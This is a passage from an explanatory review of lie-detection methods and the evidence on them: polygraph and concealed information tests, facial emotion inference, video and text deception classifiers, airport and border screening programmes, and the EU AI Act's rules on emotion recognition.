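The test's main drawback is that it suits few investigations. The police need several details that the culprit noticed and still remembers, and that an innocent suspect could not have learned from the news or an interrogator. Memory limits which details the police can use. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found stronger skin responses to its central details than to peripheral ones. The test is also little use against a suspect who admits being at the scene but claims self-defence, because they have an innocent reason to know the details. Someone who recognises the stolen ring may also have seen the theft without taking part in it.

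Japan is the only country whose police widely use the concealed information test, and they do not use comparison questions at all. About 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year. In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) calculate that this is only 0.6% of the criminal acts Japanese police investigated in 2018. They add that nobody has established the test's accuracy in real cases, and that existing field data suggest it misses many guilty people.

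Japanese examiners also use the test to find out things the police don't know. If a woman is missing, for example, they can name several cities and see whether the suspect reacts to one of them. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (2024), Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues tried a similar idea with 81 participants, some of whom knew the location of a fictional terrorist attack. When a dot moving across a map passed the target, only the informed participants breathed less and sweated more. Such a reaction can give the police somewhere to search, and the search can confirm or refute what the reaction suggested.

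### The dispute over accuracy

The comparison question test clearly does better than unaided people. Across the studies the National Research Council analysed, the median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, 0.86 corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%. The council concluded that tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided that the people tested had not learned how to beat them. It also believed that the research overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice.

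Honts and colleagues are more favourable. They pooled 138 datasets covering about 11,000 decisions, including 59 datasets that appeared after the council had finished collecting evidence. The correlation between the test's verdicts and actual guilt was 0.69, which they convert to an AUROC of 0.91. On average, the tests correctly identified 87.9% of liars and 84.3% of truthful people, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 16%. They warn that those two averages are shaky because the studies used different scoring methods and decision rules.

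Their main measure counts inconclusive results as partial failures, whereas the council's AUROC ignored them. Leaving them out can be very misleading. Schneier, in *Pentagon May Issue Pocket Lie Detectors to Afghan Soldiers*, quotes a news report about a handheld device that the Pentagon rated 82 to 90% accurate after its testers discarded the inconclusive readings. By that method, a device that is right about 68 people in 100, wrong about 12 and undecided about 20 is 85% accurate, even though it judged only 68% of them correctly.

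The larger disagreement is about field studies, which examine tests of real suspects. In Honts and colleagues' analysis, the correlation was 0.76 in the field and 0.64 in experiments. The same conversion gives AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.88. Defenders of the polygraph say that real suspects have more to lose, so their bodies react more clearly. Critics say that the field studies are biased because of how researchers establish who was guilty.

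To see how such a bias could arise, imagine many burglaries, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph no more accurate than a coin toss. The examiner tests the suspects one at a time, stops as soon as one fails, and presses that person to confess. Only guilty people ever confess. If the guilty suspect fails and confesses, the confession confirms that result. If the innocent suspect was tested first, they must have passed, and the other suspect's confession confirms that result too. But if the guilty suspect passes or the innocent one fails, nobody confesses, and a study that includes only cases with confessions leaves the case out. Such a study would find that the polygraph was right every time.

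The psychologist William Iacono published a thought experiment along these lines in 1991, according to *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019). In 2019 he and Gershon Ben-Shakhar used it again in a review of newer research, which concluded that the polygraph still had a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. Honts and colleagues object that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar treat a thought experiment as evidence. The complaint is fair, since the example shows only how large the bias could be. But the analysis by Honts and colleagues can't rule the bias out. They could not test whether accuracy depended on how field researchers confirmed guilt, because the method varied too little between studies.

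Their evidence about motivation is also weaker than it looks. Accuracy rose with motivation across all the studies, but the field studies made up the most motivated group, so a bias that inflated their accuracy would produce the same pattern. Among the experiments alone, the correlation was 0.61 when participants had nothing to gain and 0.66 when they could earn a reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. A small reward is a poor substitute for the threat of prison, but the experiments are still the safer guide because the researchers knew who was lying. Their AUROC of about 0.88 is close to the council's 0.86. Both sides also have a stake in the argument. Handler worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection tests, and Ben-Shakhar has spent much of his career on the concealed information test.

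### Screening and countermeasures

Governments often use polygraphs to screen employees when there is no particular crime to ask about, so examiners have to ask broad questions, such as whether someone has ever mishandled secret material. Two people who have committed the same minor breach may interpret and react to that question differently. The National Research Council therefore judged that screening is almost certainly less accurate than tests about a known incident. Spies are also so rare that a test strict enough to catch most of them would wrongly implicate at least hundreds of innocent employees for each spy it caught. A more lenient test would miss most spies.

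The polygraph may still be useful if people believe in it, whether or not it works. Some confess because they expect the machine to expose them, and others may decide not to break the rules. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph examiner than to an interrogator with an inert box they believe is a polygraph. It worried more about security officials who believe in the test, because they may relax other precautions around anyone who has passed.

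People can also try to beat the test, since deliberate mental or physical effort can change every reaction that a polygraph records. The council saw enough evidence to worry that people might be able to learn effective methods. The evidence did not show whether examiners can spot such efforts when they look for them. Spies are the most likely to have the training and motive, so a polygraph may work worst against the people a security agency most wants to catch.

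### Voices, eyes and brains

Voice-stress analysis is supposed to find signs of stress in recorded speech. In the best-known field test, from 2007, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues asked more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use and checked their answers with urine tests. Two commercial programs caught 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. Even a program that measured stress perfectly would share the polygraph's problem that honest people get stressed too.

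Tests of the eyes have done better. Converus sells one called EyeDetect, in which a camera tracks people's pupils and eye movements as they respond to statements on a screen. In 2012 Anne Cook and colleagues reported that a similar test correctly classified 85% of participants in mock-crime experiments. The main weakness is a lack of independent replication. The Intercept (2023) quotes a member of Converus's advisory board who said in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect because the data behind it were limited and came mostly from one laboratory. The Pentagon has moved its own research on eye movements from the laboratory to field trials, according to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*.

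Brain measurements work best as a form of the concealed information test. Electrodes on the scalp can record a brain wave called the P300, which is larger when someone notices a rare and meaningful item, such as the stolen ring in a list of other jewellery. In a 2014 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, the effect size was 1.89 for the P300 and 1.55 for skin conductance. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* also reports the 1.55 figure. But a P300 test requires the same secret details as any other concealed information test, and more delicate equipment.

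Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, has produced even more impressive results, but it is easy to disrupt. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used it to identify every participant who was hiding information, but only 33% once the participants used simple countermeasures.

### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the US government, still wants to use the polygraph. In its budget request for 2027, it asked for $30.3 million over five years to modernise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, gives the sums as $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million a year until 2031. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. The agency wants AI to score the recordings, software to help examiners decide, and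 sensors that work without touching the person. It plans to use the results to vet staff and look for insider threats. The National Research Council thought the polygraph too inaccurate for this kind of screening.

The Pentagon has been working on remote sensors for years. The Intercept (2015) describes an Army project called RED-FLAG, which was meant to watch the pores of unsuspecting people from another room. It never got beyond development. In 2023 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose two companies to build new prototypes. One, Presage Technologies, says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. The other, Altec Research, tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. If these devices work, they will collect much the same information as a polygraph, perhaps without the person's knowledge.

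The plans attracted attention because Pentagon investigators were already using polygraphs to find the sources of press leaks and had tested about 50 officers on the Joint Staff. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, which spoke to several sceptical experts. One of them, the law professor Marion Oswald, feared that officials would use the new technology more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool.

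It is not clear how much AI the programme will involve. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reports that in July the Pentagon was still preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements. When Defense News asked about criticism of these plans, the agency replied on 30 September that its active research did not include generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out analysing voices, coding facial expressions and studying very brief ones, but said it would keep monitoring such technologies in case they became useful.

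In its statement, the agency did not mention other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had already sought proposals for automated language analysis. The agency may have dropped the idea or simply chosen not to discuss it. Nothing the agency said rules out AI scoring of bodily reactions, the part of the plan closest to the traditional polygraph.

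### What AI could add

A program can use more of a recording than an examiner can and weight each part more suitably. In 2003 the National Research Council thought that this might improve accuracy a little, but found that no one had demonstrated it. Machine learning is now far better, so the disappointing results of those early programs are weak evidence of what a modern one could do.

A modern program would still need many tests for which somebody knows who lied. If its developers relied on confessions, they would mostly be training it on cases the original examiner got right. The program could then learn to copy examiners, including their mistakes, and appear extremely accurate when tested on other cases confirmed by confession.

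AI might be more useful for the concealed information test, whose questions already separate people who know a detail from people who don't. According to Matsuda and colleagues, about a quarter of people show no usable skin response. A program might learn to make better use of their other reactions, but it could not supply the secret detail that the police need to ask about.

For the comparison question test, how much AI can help depends on how far the reactions of liars and truth-tellers overlap. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

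1 − overlap/2.

In the experiments that Honts and colleagues pooled, the scores of liars and truth-tellers overlapped by about 40%, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, no rule based on these scores could be right more than about 80% of the time. AI might raise this limit somewhat by finding patterns in the full recordings that the scores leave out. New sensors might raise it further if lying produces a reaction that fear and embarrassment do not. Nobody has found such a reaction so far. The deception researcher Sophie van der Zee told MIT Technology Review that there is "still no Pinocchio's nose". If an officer who leaked a document and a colleague who fears being blamed for it react in the same way, no program can use the recordings to tell them apart.

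## Whether a face reveals emotion or deceit

A camera can record a face from across a room, without electrodes or the person's help, which makes the face an attractive place to look for lies. A program that looks for lies this way usually has to infer facial movements from the video, an emotion from the movements, and a lie from the emotion. A mistake at any of these steps can make an honest person a suspect. Suppose a border guard asks an honest traveller who packed her suitcase, and the program classifies her as afraid and probably lying. It may have mistaken a shadow for raised eyebrows. She may have raised her eyebrows because the question surprised her. Or she may have been afraid of missing her flight.

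### From video to movement

Researchers usually describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It numbers each visible movement, called an action unit. Lowering the brow is action unit 4, and pulling up the corners of the lips is 12. A trained coder studies a photograph or video and notes which units are active. In one common version, the face that people associate with anger combines the units for lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lower eyelids and tightened lips.

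Software can now do this coding quickly. This is the easiest of the three inferences to check, because anyone can compare the result with the video, but programs still make mistakes. For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues had three experts code 604 photographs of actors by hand, because their certified coders had found that automatic programs consistently got certain action units wrong. A face that is moving, badly lit or half turned away is presumably even harder to code.

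Even perfect coding of facial movements would only describe the face. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who worked on the study, says in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* that companies claiming to detect anger probably have, at best, programs that detect scowling.

### From movement to emotion

Barrett had already led a large review of the evidence that faces show what people feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It drew on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019).

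Barrett and colleagues set four conditions that a facial expression must meet before anyone can safely infer an emotion from it. People who feel the emotion must make the expression often (reliability), and people who don't feel it must make the expression rarely (specificity). Both patterns must hold across different studies, situations and cultures (generalisability). Researchers also need evidence other than the face that the person is in that emotional state (validity). Barrett and colleagues counted rates of 70 to 90% as strong evidence of reliability or specificity, 40 to 69% as moderate, and 20 to 39% as weak.

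Reliability, the chance that someone feeling an emotion makes a particular face, is not enough for a program to infer emotion. The program needs the chance that someone making that face feels the emotion, which can be much lower. For example, most people cry when they chop onions, but few people who are crying have been chopping onions.

The faces did poorly even on reliability. In 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people having one of the six emotions made the predicted face 22% of the time on average, and the figures for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35%. Barrett said in the university's announcement that angry people scowl about 25% of the time, and Le Mau and colleagues give about 30%. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, which includes partial scowls. All of these figures are weak by the review's standard, and they mean that angry people usually don't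 scowl.

Most studies did not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown. The studies that did report it had discouraging results. Many psychologists regard a smile that also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of genuine happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Whether winners smiled this way depended more on interacting with an audience than on how happy they felt.

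The idea that faces reveal emotions seems obvious partly because of how researchers tested it. They often showed people posed photographs and asked them to choose an emotion from a short list. Someone who sees a scowl and can choose only from happiness, fear, surprise, anger, sadness and disgust will probably choose anger. When researchers offered other options, people often called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". People from the Trobriand Islands, in Papua New Guinea, consistently saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat to attack. People asked to pose anger or fear also match the predicted face much more closely than people who feel those emotions, so a program that learns from posed photographs may learn a stereotype.

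### What the defenders say

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later version of the meta-analysis behind the 22% figure, led to a direct dispute. It found that an emotion and its complete predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 if partial expressions also counted. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted facial expressions.

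Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the association is larger than a typical effect in social psychology, which is a third smaller in some comparisons, and larger than 76% of the effects found by earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. This is a good reason to reject the claim that faces and feelings are unrelated. But an association can be large for social psychology and still be a poor guide to what one person feels. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to d = 0.63 and an accuracy of about 62%, by the conversion used earlier for combined cues. The conversion is rough here because the correlation concerns how strong an emotion is rather than whether it is present.

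Other defenders argue that the review tested too simple a theory. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner make this case in a commentary that accompanied it. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* explains, they accept that faces don't match six emotions one to one. They want researchers to study many more emotional states, and to measure the voice, head and body along with the face. Ekman has defended the older view that some expressions are universal. In 2016 he reported that 80% of the 149 emotion researchers who answered his survey saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice.

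Cowen and Keltner's best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study of six million videos from 144 countries. They and their colleagues trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of expression and compared these with what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sports contest. Particular expressions tended to go with particular situations, and about 70% of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world. That is hard to explain if facial movements are arbitrary. But the network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, and nobody measured what the people in the videos felt.

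A 2024 study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, came closer to measuring feelings. It used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces carry information about emotion, but a program that has to judge one stranger from a few seconds of video still can't rely on it.

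### Actors with and without a story

The actors in Le Mau and colleagues' study had posed for the photographer Howard Schatz, who gave them detailed scenarios without naming an emotion. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley. The researchers asked 839 people to rate how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions, and used these ratings to decide which emotion each actor was portraying. They then compared the actor's face with the predicted face for that emotion, using the score

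m = 2 × (movements that both faces share) / (movements in one face + movements in the other).

For example, if an actor makes three movements and two of them are among the four in the predicted face, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions. It was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, though only two scenarios evoked awe.

When the scenario called for anger, the actors scowled about 30% of the time, and about half of their scowls came in scenarios that evoked something else. A program that treated every scowl as anger would have missed most of the anger and mislabeled about half of the scowls. In the most intense scenarios, the actors made the predicted faces no more often, and those faces were even less specific to any one emotion, perhaps because those scenarios tended to evoke several.

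The researchers also asked 842 people to judge the faces alone and 845 to judge each face together with its scenario. The combined judgements correlated 0.84 with judgements of the scenario alone and 0.66 with judgements of the face alone. Judgements of the face alone and the scenario alone correlated only 0.37. People seem to have relied mainly on the scenario, although the face made some difference.

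These were still photographs of people acting, so they leave out real feeling and the timing of an expression. But actors want their audience to understand them, so their faces should, if anything, be easier to read than the face of someone with something to hide.

### From emotion to lying

Even a program that could detect exactly what a person feels would have the same problem as the polygraph, because honest people under suspicion get frightened too. Ekman himself warned against forgetting this. He called the mistake the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's fear as proof of her guilt.

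Made-up numbers can show how weaknesses in the three inferences add up. Imagine that fear is twice as common among liars as among truth-tellers, at 40% and 20%. People who are afraid show the predicted face 22% of the time, the average in Barrett and colleagues' review, and people who aren't afraid show it 5% of the time. The share of liars who show the face is then

0.40 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.118,

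and the same sum for truth-tellers gives 0.084. Finally, imagine that the software notices the face 90% of the time when it is there, and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it isn't.

| What the program goes by | Liars flagged | Truth-tellers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's actual fear | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| The fearful face, coded perfectly | 11.8% | 8.4% | 58% |
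| The fearful face, coded with some errors | 15.0% | 12.1% | 55% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of lies and truths. If only 5% of statements were lies, about 6% of the flags in the bottom row would be right, hardly better than flagging statements at random. Better cameras could raise the 55% in this example to 58% at most. Exceeding 58% would require facial expressions that are a better sign of fear, or an emotion that is a better sign of lying.

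### Micro-expressions

The theory of micro-expressions is an attempt to get around this problem. Ekman argues that a person who hides an emotion may show it briefly before suppressing it, and that this expression reveals what the person really feels because it is involuntary. A micro-expression is usually defined as lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* notes that the television series *Lie to Me*, whose main character was modelled on Ekman, brought the idea to a wide public.

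Micro-expressions are useful for detecting lies only if liars produce them fairly often, honest people produce them much less often, and an observer or program can spot them. In 2008 Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke measured how often they occur. They showed people disturbing, sad, happy and neutral pictures and asked them to respond with a genuine or false expression. Coders then examined 697 expressions frame by frame. They found micro-expressions in about 2% of them, always in only the upper or lower half of the face, and some appeared when people were being genuine. False expressions contained more traces of other emotions than genuine ones, but the traces usually lasted too long to count as micro-expressions.

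David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang reported a more favourable result in 2018. They interviewed people about whether they planned to commit a mock crime, and brief expressions of negative emotion helped to distinguish liars from truth-tellers. The difference appeared for expressions of up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, again longer than the usual definition allows. Brief expressions may therefore carry some information, at least when the liar has strong feelings to hide, but a difference between groups is not enough to judge whether one person is lying.

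In 2019 Sarah Jordan and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to Ekman's micro-expression training, a bogus course or no training. Each person then judged five videos. Those who had taken the real course were no better at detecting lies than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. With so few judgements, the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one large enough to justify using the course to pick out suspects. Software can examine every frame and might notice micro-expressions that people miss, but most liars never make any.

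### How video lie detectors work

Many newer programs learn from examples rather than from a theory about which expressions matter. Researchers train a neural network on clips labelled as lies or truths to find whatever patterns separate the two.

*Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Lin, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, which came second in a 2025 competition. The system takes 32 images of the face from each clip. Other programs measure the action units, direction of gaze and apparent emotion from 64 images. The system converts the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the voice has at each pitch over time. Neural networks turn each kind of information into a list of numbers, and another network combines the lists and produces a verdict. During training, the system repeatedly adjusts its calculations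 to bring its verdicts closer to the labels.

A network can be trained to predict lying directly from movement, but its results are hard to interpret because it may learn differences between the recordings instead of signs of lying. One widely used collection contains 121 clips from real trials and crime programmes. The labels come from verdicts and exonerations, so a wrongful conviction would cause an honest denial to be labelled a lie. The truthful clips include statements by people whom the Innocence Project helped to clear. If their interviews look different from courtroom footage, a program could score well by recognising the setting.

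In Bag-of-Lies, another collection, 35 people described pictures and chose when to lie. In a set from Miami University, each of 80 people described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once dishonestly. This design is better because a program can't succeed just by learning that certain people look shifty. Two more sets come from television game shows. In one round of a British show, a contestant claimed to have passed a toilet roll under a cubicle wall to Madonna, and the opposing team correctly called it a lie.

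Lin, Mai and colleagues found that the clips differ greatly between collections. The sounds were so distinctive that each collection formed an almost separate cluster. A program that does well on new clips from a collection it was trained on may therefore fail on clips from other collections. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *DecepGPT*. Their program, a language model adapted to handle sound and video, writes a short report on the speaker's behaviour before giving a verdict. They first trained and tested it on different clips from the same collection, then trained it on two collections and tested it on a third.

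| Test clips | Trained on the same collection | Trained on two other collections |
|---|---|---|
| British game show | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Miami University | 61.3% | 57.2% |

The program averaged 60% accuracy on unfamiliar collections, better than the 53 to 54% that two older programs scored in the same test. On the game show, though, its advantage over chance was about two fifths smaller when it had not trained on clips from that show.

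Huang and colleagues also assembled 1,695 clips from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a game in which three people claim the same identity and two of them are lying. *DecepGPT* was right about 63% of the time when it was trained and tested on clips from the same country, and about 58% of the time when it was tested on another country. The 63% can't be read as if guessing scored 50%, because two thirds of the clips are lies and a program that always answered "lie" would score 67% on the whole set. That program would never identify a truth-teller, though, and *DecepGPT* may be detecting something useful that accuracy doesn't reflect.

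### Two competitions

Competitions are a useful check on such results because the organisers, not the programmers, run the final test. Lin, Ma and colleagues organised one, described in *SVC 2025* (2025), to find programs that work on unfamiliar material. The best three of 21 teams scored 62.4%, 60.4% and 58.9%.

Even these scores may overstate how well the programs detect lies. According to Lin, Mai and colleagues, who came second, the final clips came from the British game show and one other collection, and their program had trained on other clips from both. An ordinary program with the same training scored only 54.9%. In an earlier round, the test clips came from *Box of Lies*, an American game they had not used for training, and their program scored between 58.4% and 63.4%, depending on which collection it had trained on. The percentages they report all fit a test of 101 clips, in which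 case each score could easily be off by 10 points.

The second competition attracted 18 teams. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report that the top three scored 71.4%, 57.6% and 57.2%. The gap between first and second is even larger than it looks. Zhu and colleagues also give each team's F1 score, a measure of how well a program identifies one of the two classes, in this case either lies or truths:

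F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors),

where hits are the clips of that class it labelled correctly, and errors are all the clips it got wrong. The second team's F1 was only 0.077. With 42.4% of clips wrong, its hits must have been about 1.8% of all clips. The remaining 55.8% that it got right all belonged to the other class. Anyone who gave every clip that one answer would therefore have scored at least 55.8%, within two points of second place.

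The winner clearly did better than that. Its program described the measured facial movements and apparent emotions in ordinary sentences, then passed these descriptions to a language model, which rated the speaker's mental effort, emotional conflict and suppression. A score of 71% is close to what careful human analysis of a transcript achieves. But nobody has shown that the ratings measure those states, and the best of 18 entries has usually had some luck. Zhu and colleagues do not describe the final clips, so it's also unclear how unfamiliar the clips were.

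### Airports and borders

Governments tried to detect deceit from people's behaviour without waiting for better evidence. The largest attempt was the American airport programme mentioned earlier, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), on which the Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million from 2007 to 2013. The Skeptic reports that officers looked for 94 signs, including micro-expressions. They questioned and searched passengers who showed enough signs, and could refer them to the police. The Skeptic also reports that the programme led to racial profiling.

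The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, found in 2010 that the Transportation Security Administration had introduced SPOT nationwide before establishing that it had a valid scientific basis. Between May 2004 and August 2008, which includes the trial period, officers picked out about 152,000 passengers for extra screening. This led to 1,083 arrests, or 0.7% of those picked out, mostly for reasons such as immigration status, outstanding warrants and false documents. The auditors could not tell whether SPOT had ever caught a terrorist.

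The only substantial evidence for SPOT was a 2011 Department of Homeland Security report that it found many more high-risk passengers than random selection did. The auditors did not accept this, partly because officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected and might have examined them less carefully. In 2013 the auditors also found that some officers had referred nobody in 160 hours while others had referred as many as 26 people, which suggests that officers weren't applying the same standard. They recommended that the agency limit further funding. The agency shortened its list of signs to 36, but in 2017 the auditors found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

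The European Union's iBorderCtrl project tried to automate a task similar to the one people did in SPOT. It ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU funding, and its partners tested it with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their small facial movements for signs of deceit. A human guard would then receive a risk score.

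In an early test with about 30 people playing honest travellers or smugglers, the software was right about 75% of the time. That would be far too low for a real border, even if the software did as well there. If 100 of every 10,000 travellers lied, it would flag 75 of them along with 2,475 honest people, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. A reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered 16 questions truthfully, but it labelled four of her answers false. The EU never put the system into regular use, and outsiders still can't fully assess it. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, but the EU's courts let officials withhold many of them to protect the developers' commercial interests.

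### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has since restricted this kind of technology. Its preamble says that systems for inferring emotions have limited reliability, lack specificity and don't generalise well, the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues identified.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under European Commission guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as the face, voice or heartbeat. An employer may not use AI with a camera to judge whether a job applicant is anxious, but the ban doesn't cover software that guesses the applicant's mood from the wording of an email. Software may also detect a smile, as long as it doesn't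 infer how the person feels.

Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, as do polygraphs and similar AI tools that police, migration or border authorities use. Makers of these systems will have to control risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime.

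A successor to iBorderCtrl could therefore be lawful if it complied with these requirements and other EU law. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European intelligence agency from screening its own staff with a camera.

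## Classifiers trained to spot lies in text

People judge whether strangers are lying about as well from a transcript as from video with sound, which suggests that a lie detector could work from text alone. Text is also cheap to collect and easy for a computer to process. Over the past 25 years, researchers have trained thousands of classifiers to sort written or transcribed statements into lies and truths. On average, these programs do much better than people on the statements researchers test them on, but it is far less certain that they would do better on other lies.

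### How a classifier learns

These classifiers learn from statements labelled as truths or lies. For Hippocorpus, a widely used collection, some people described a memorable event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Other people read a summary, imagined the event and wrote a story about it. Lie-detection researchers count the remembered stories as truths and the imagined ones as lies, although the collection's creators built it to study memory and imagination.

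The next step is to turn each statement into numbers. A simple method, called a bag of words, counts words and short phrases, ignoring where they appear. Dictionary programs measure what share of the words belong to categories such as emotion, time or reasoning, which lets researchers automate parts of manual methods such as Reality Monitoring. Newer programs use embeddings, long lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

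Training then finds a way of combining the numbers that separates lies from truths. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, every number x has a weight w, and

probability of a lie = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. If the liars in a collection mention fewer dates, for example, the weight for dates will probably end up negative. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and training it further on labelled statements.

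Finally, researchers test the classifier on statements it has not seen, because it may have memorised the ones it was trained on. They often divide a collection into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this until they have tested on every part. A harder test uses statements from a separate collection.

For *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) trained two classifiers on 4,542 Hippocorpus stories and tested them on another 505. A fine-tuned language model was right 78% of the time. A bag-of-words classifier was right 64% of the time, correctly labeling 80% of the lies but only 46% of the truths. Its most influential terms included "ago", "year", "recent" and "month ago". People who remember a real event may take more care to say when it happened, or they may have used these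 words because the instructions asked them for a recent event. The classifier's accuracy on these stories can't show which explanation is right.

### Twenty-five years of results

The review by Loconte and colleagues covers 289 reports on 6,136 classifiers. They could pool 3,653 of these, tested on 97 datasets, and found an average accuracy of 74.4% on equal numbers of lies and truths (95% confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4%). That is about 20 percentage points better than the average person. Accuracy was higher when the numbers were unequal, but when 90% of the statements were of one kind, the predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% anyone could get by always giving the more common answer.

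The average conceals enormous variation. Loconte and colleagues attribute 99.6% of the differences in accuracy to real differences between datasets and reports, rather than to chance in who or what the researchers happened to test. They measured accuracy as log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. The average was 1.07, and their estimates of the variation between datasets and between reports imply a standard deviation of

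√(0.29 + 0.55) ≈ 0.92.

If the results follow a bell curve on this scale, about two thirds of them fall between 0.15 and 1.99, which is equivalent to between 54% and 88% accuracy. A classifier near the bottom of that range is no better at spotting lies than an ordinary person.

To explain the variation, Loconte and colleagues estimated how accuracy changes with one feature of a study when the others stay the same. Most of the figures below are above 74.4% because they reflect the actual mix of studies, including those with unequal numbers of lies and truths.

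| Feature of the study | Predicted accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offline experiment | 62.0% | 45.4–75.6% |
| Online experiment | 80.5% | 74.3–85.4% |
| Simple statistical classifier | 79.9% | 74.7–83.6% |
| Transformer model, such as BERT | 83.4% | 79.0–86.6% |
| Large language model | 78.7% | 73.4–82.6% |
| Cross-validation within one dataset | 81.1% | 76.4–84.7% |
| Test on a different dataset | 76.4% | 70.7–80.7% |

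The gap between offline and online experiments is the largest in the table. Offline experiments take place in person, often in a laboratory, and tend to be small, with a median of 277 statements per report, compared with 1,031 for online experiments. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the online classifiers did better because they had more examples to learn from. That is plausible, but the estimate for offline experiments is so uncertain that those classifiers could have been fairly accurate or no better than guessing.

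Newer technology made little difference. Representing text with embeddings instead of simpler methods raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while large language models were 1.2 points less accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to the large models, because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without first training them on labelled lies, as they usually had with the other programs. Only 12 of the pooled reports used large models, and the review ends with 2025, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models of 2026.

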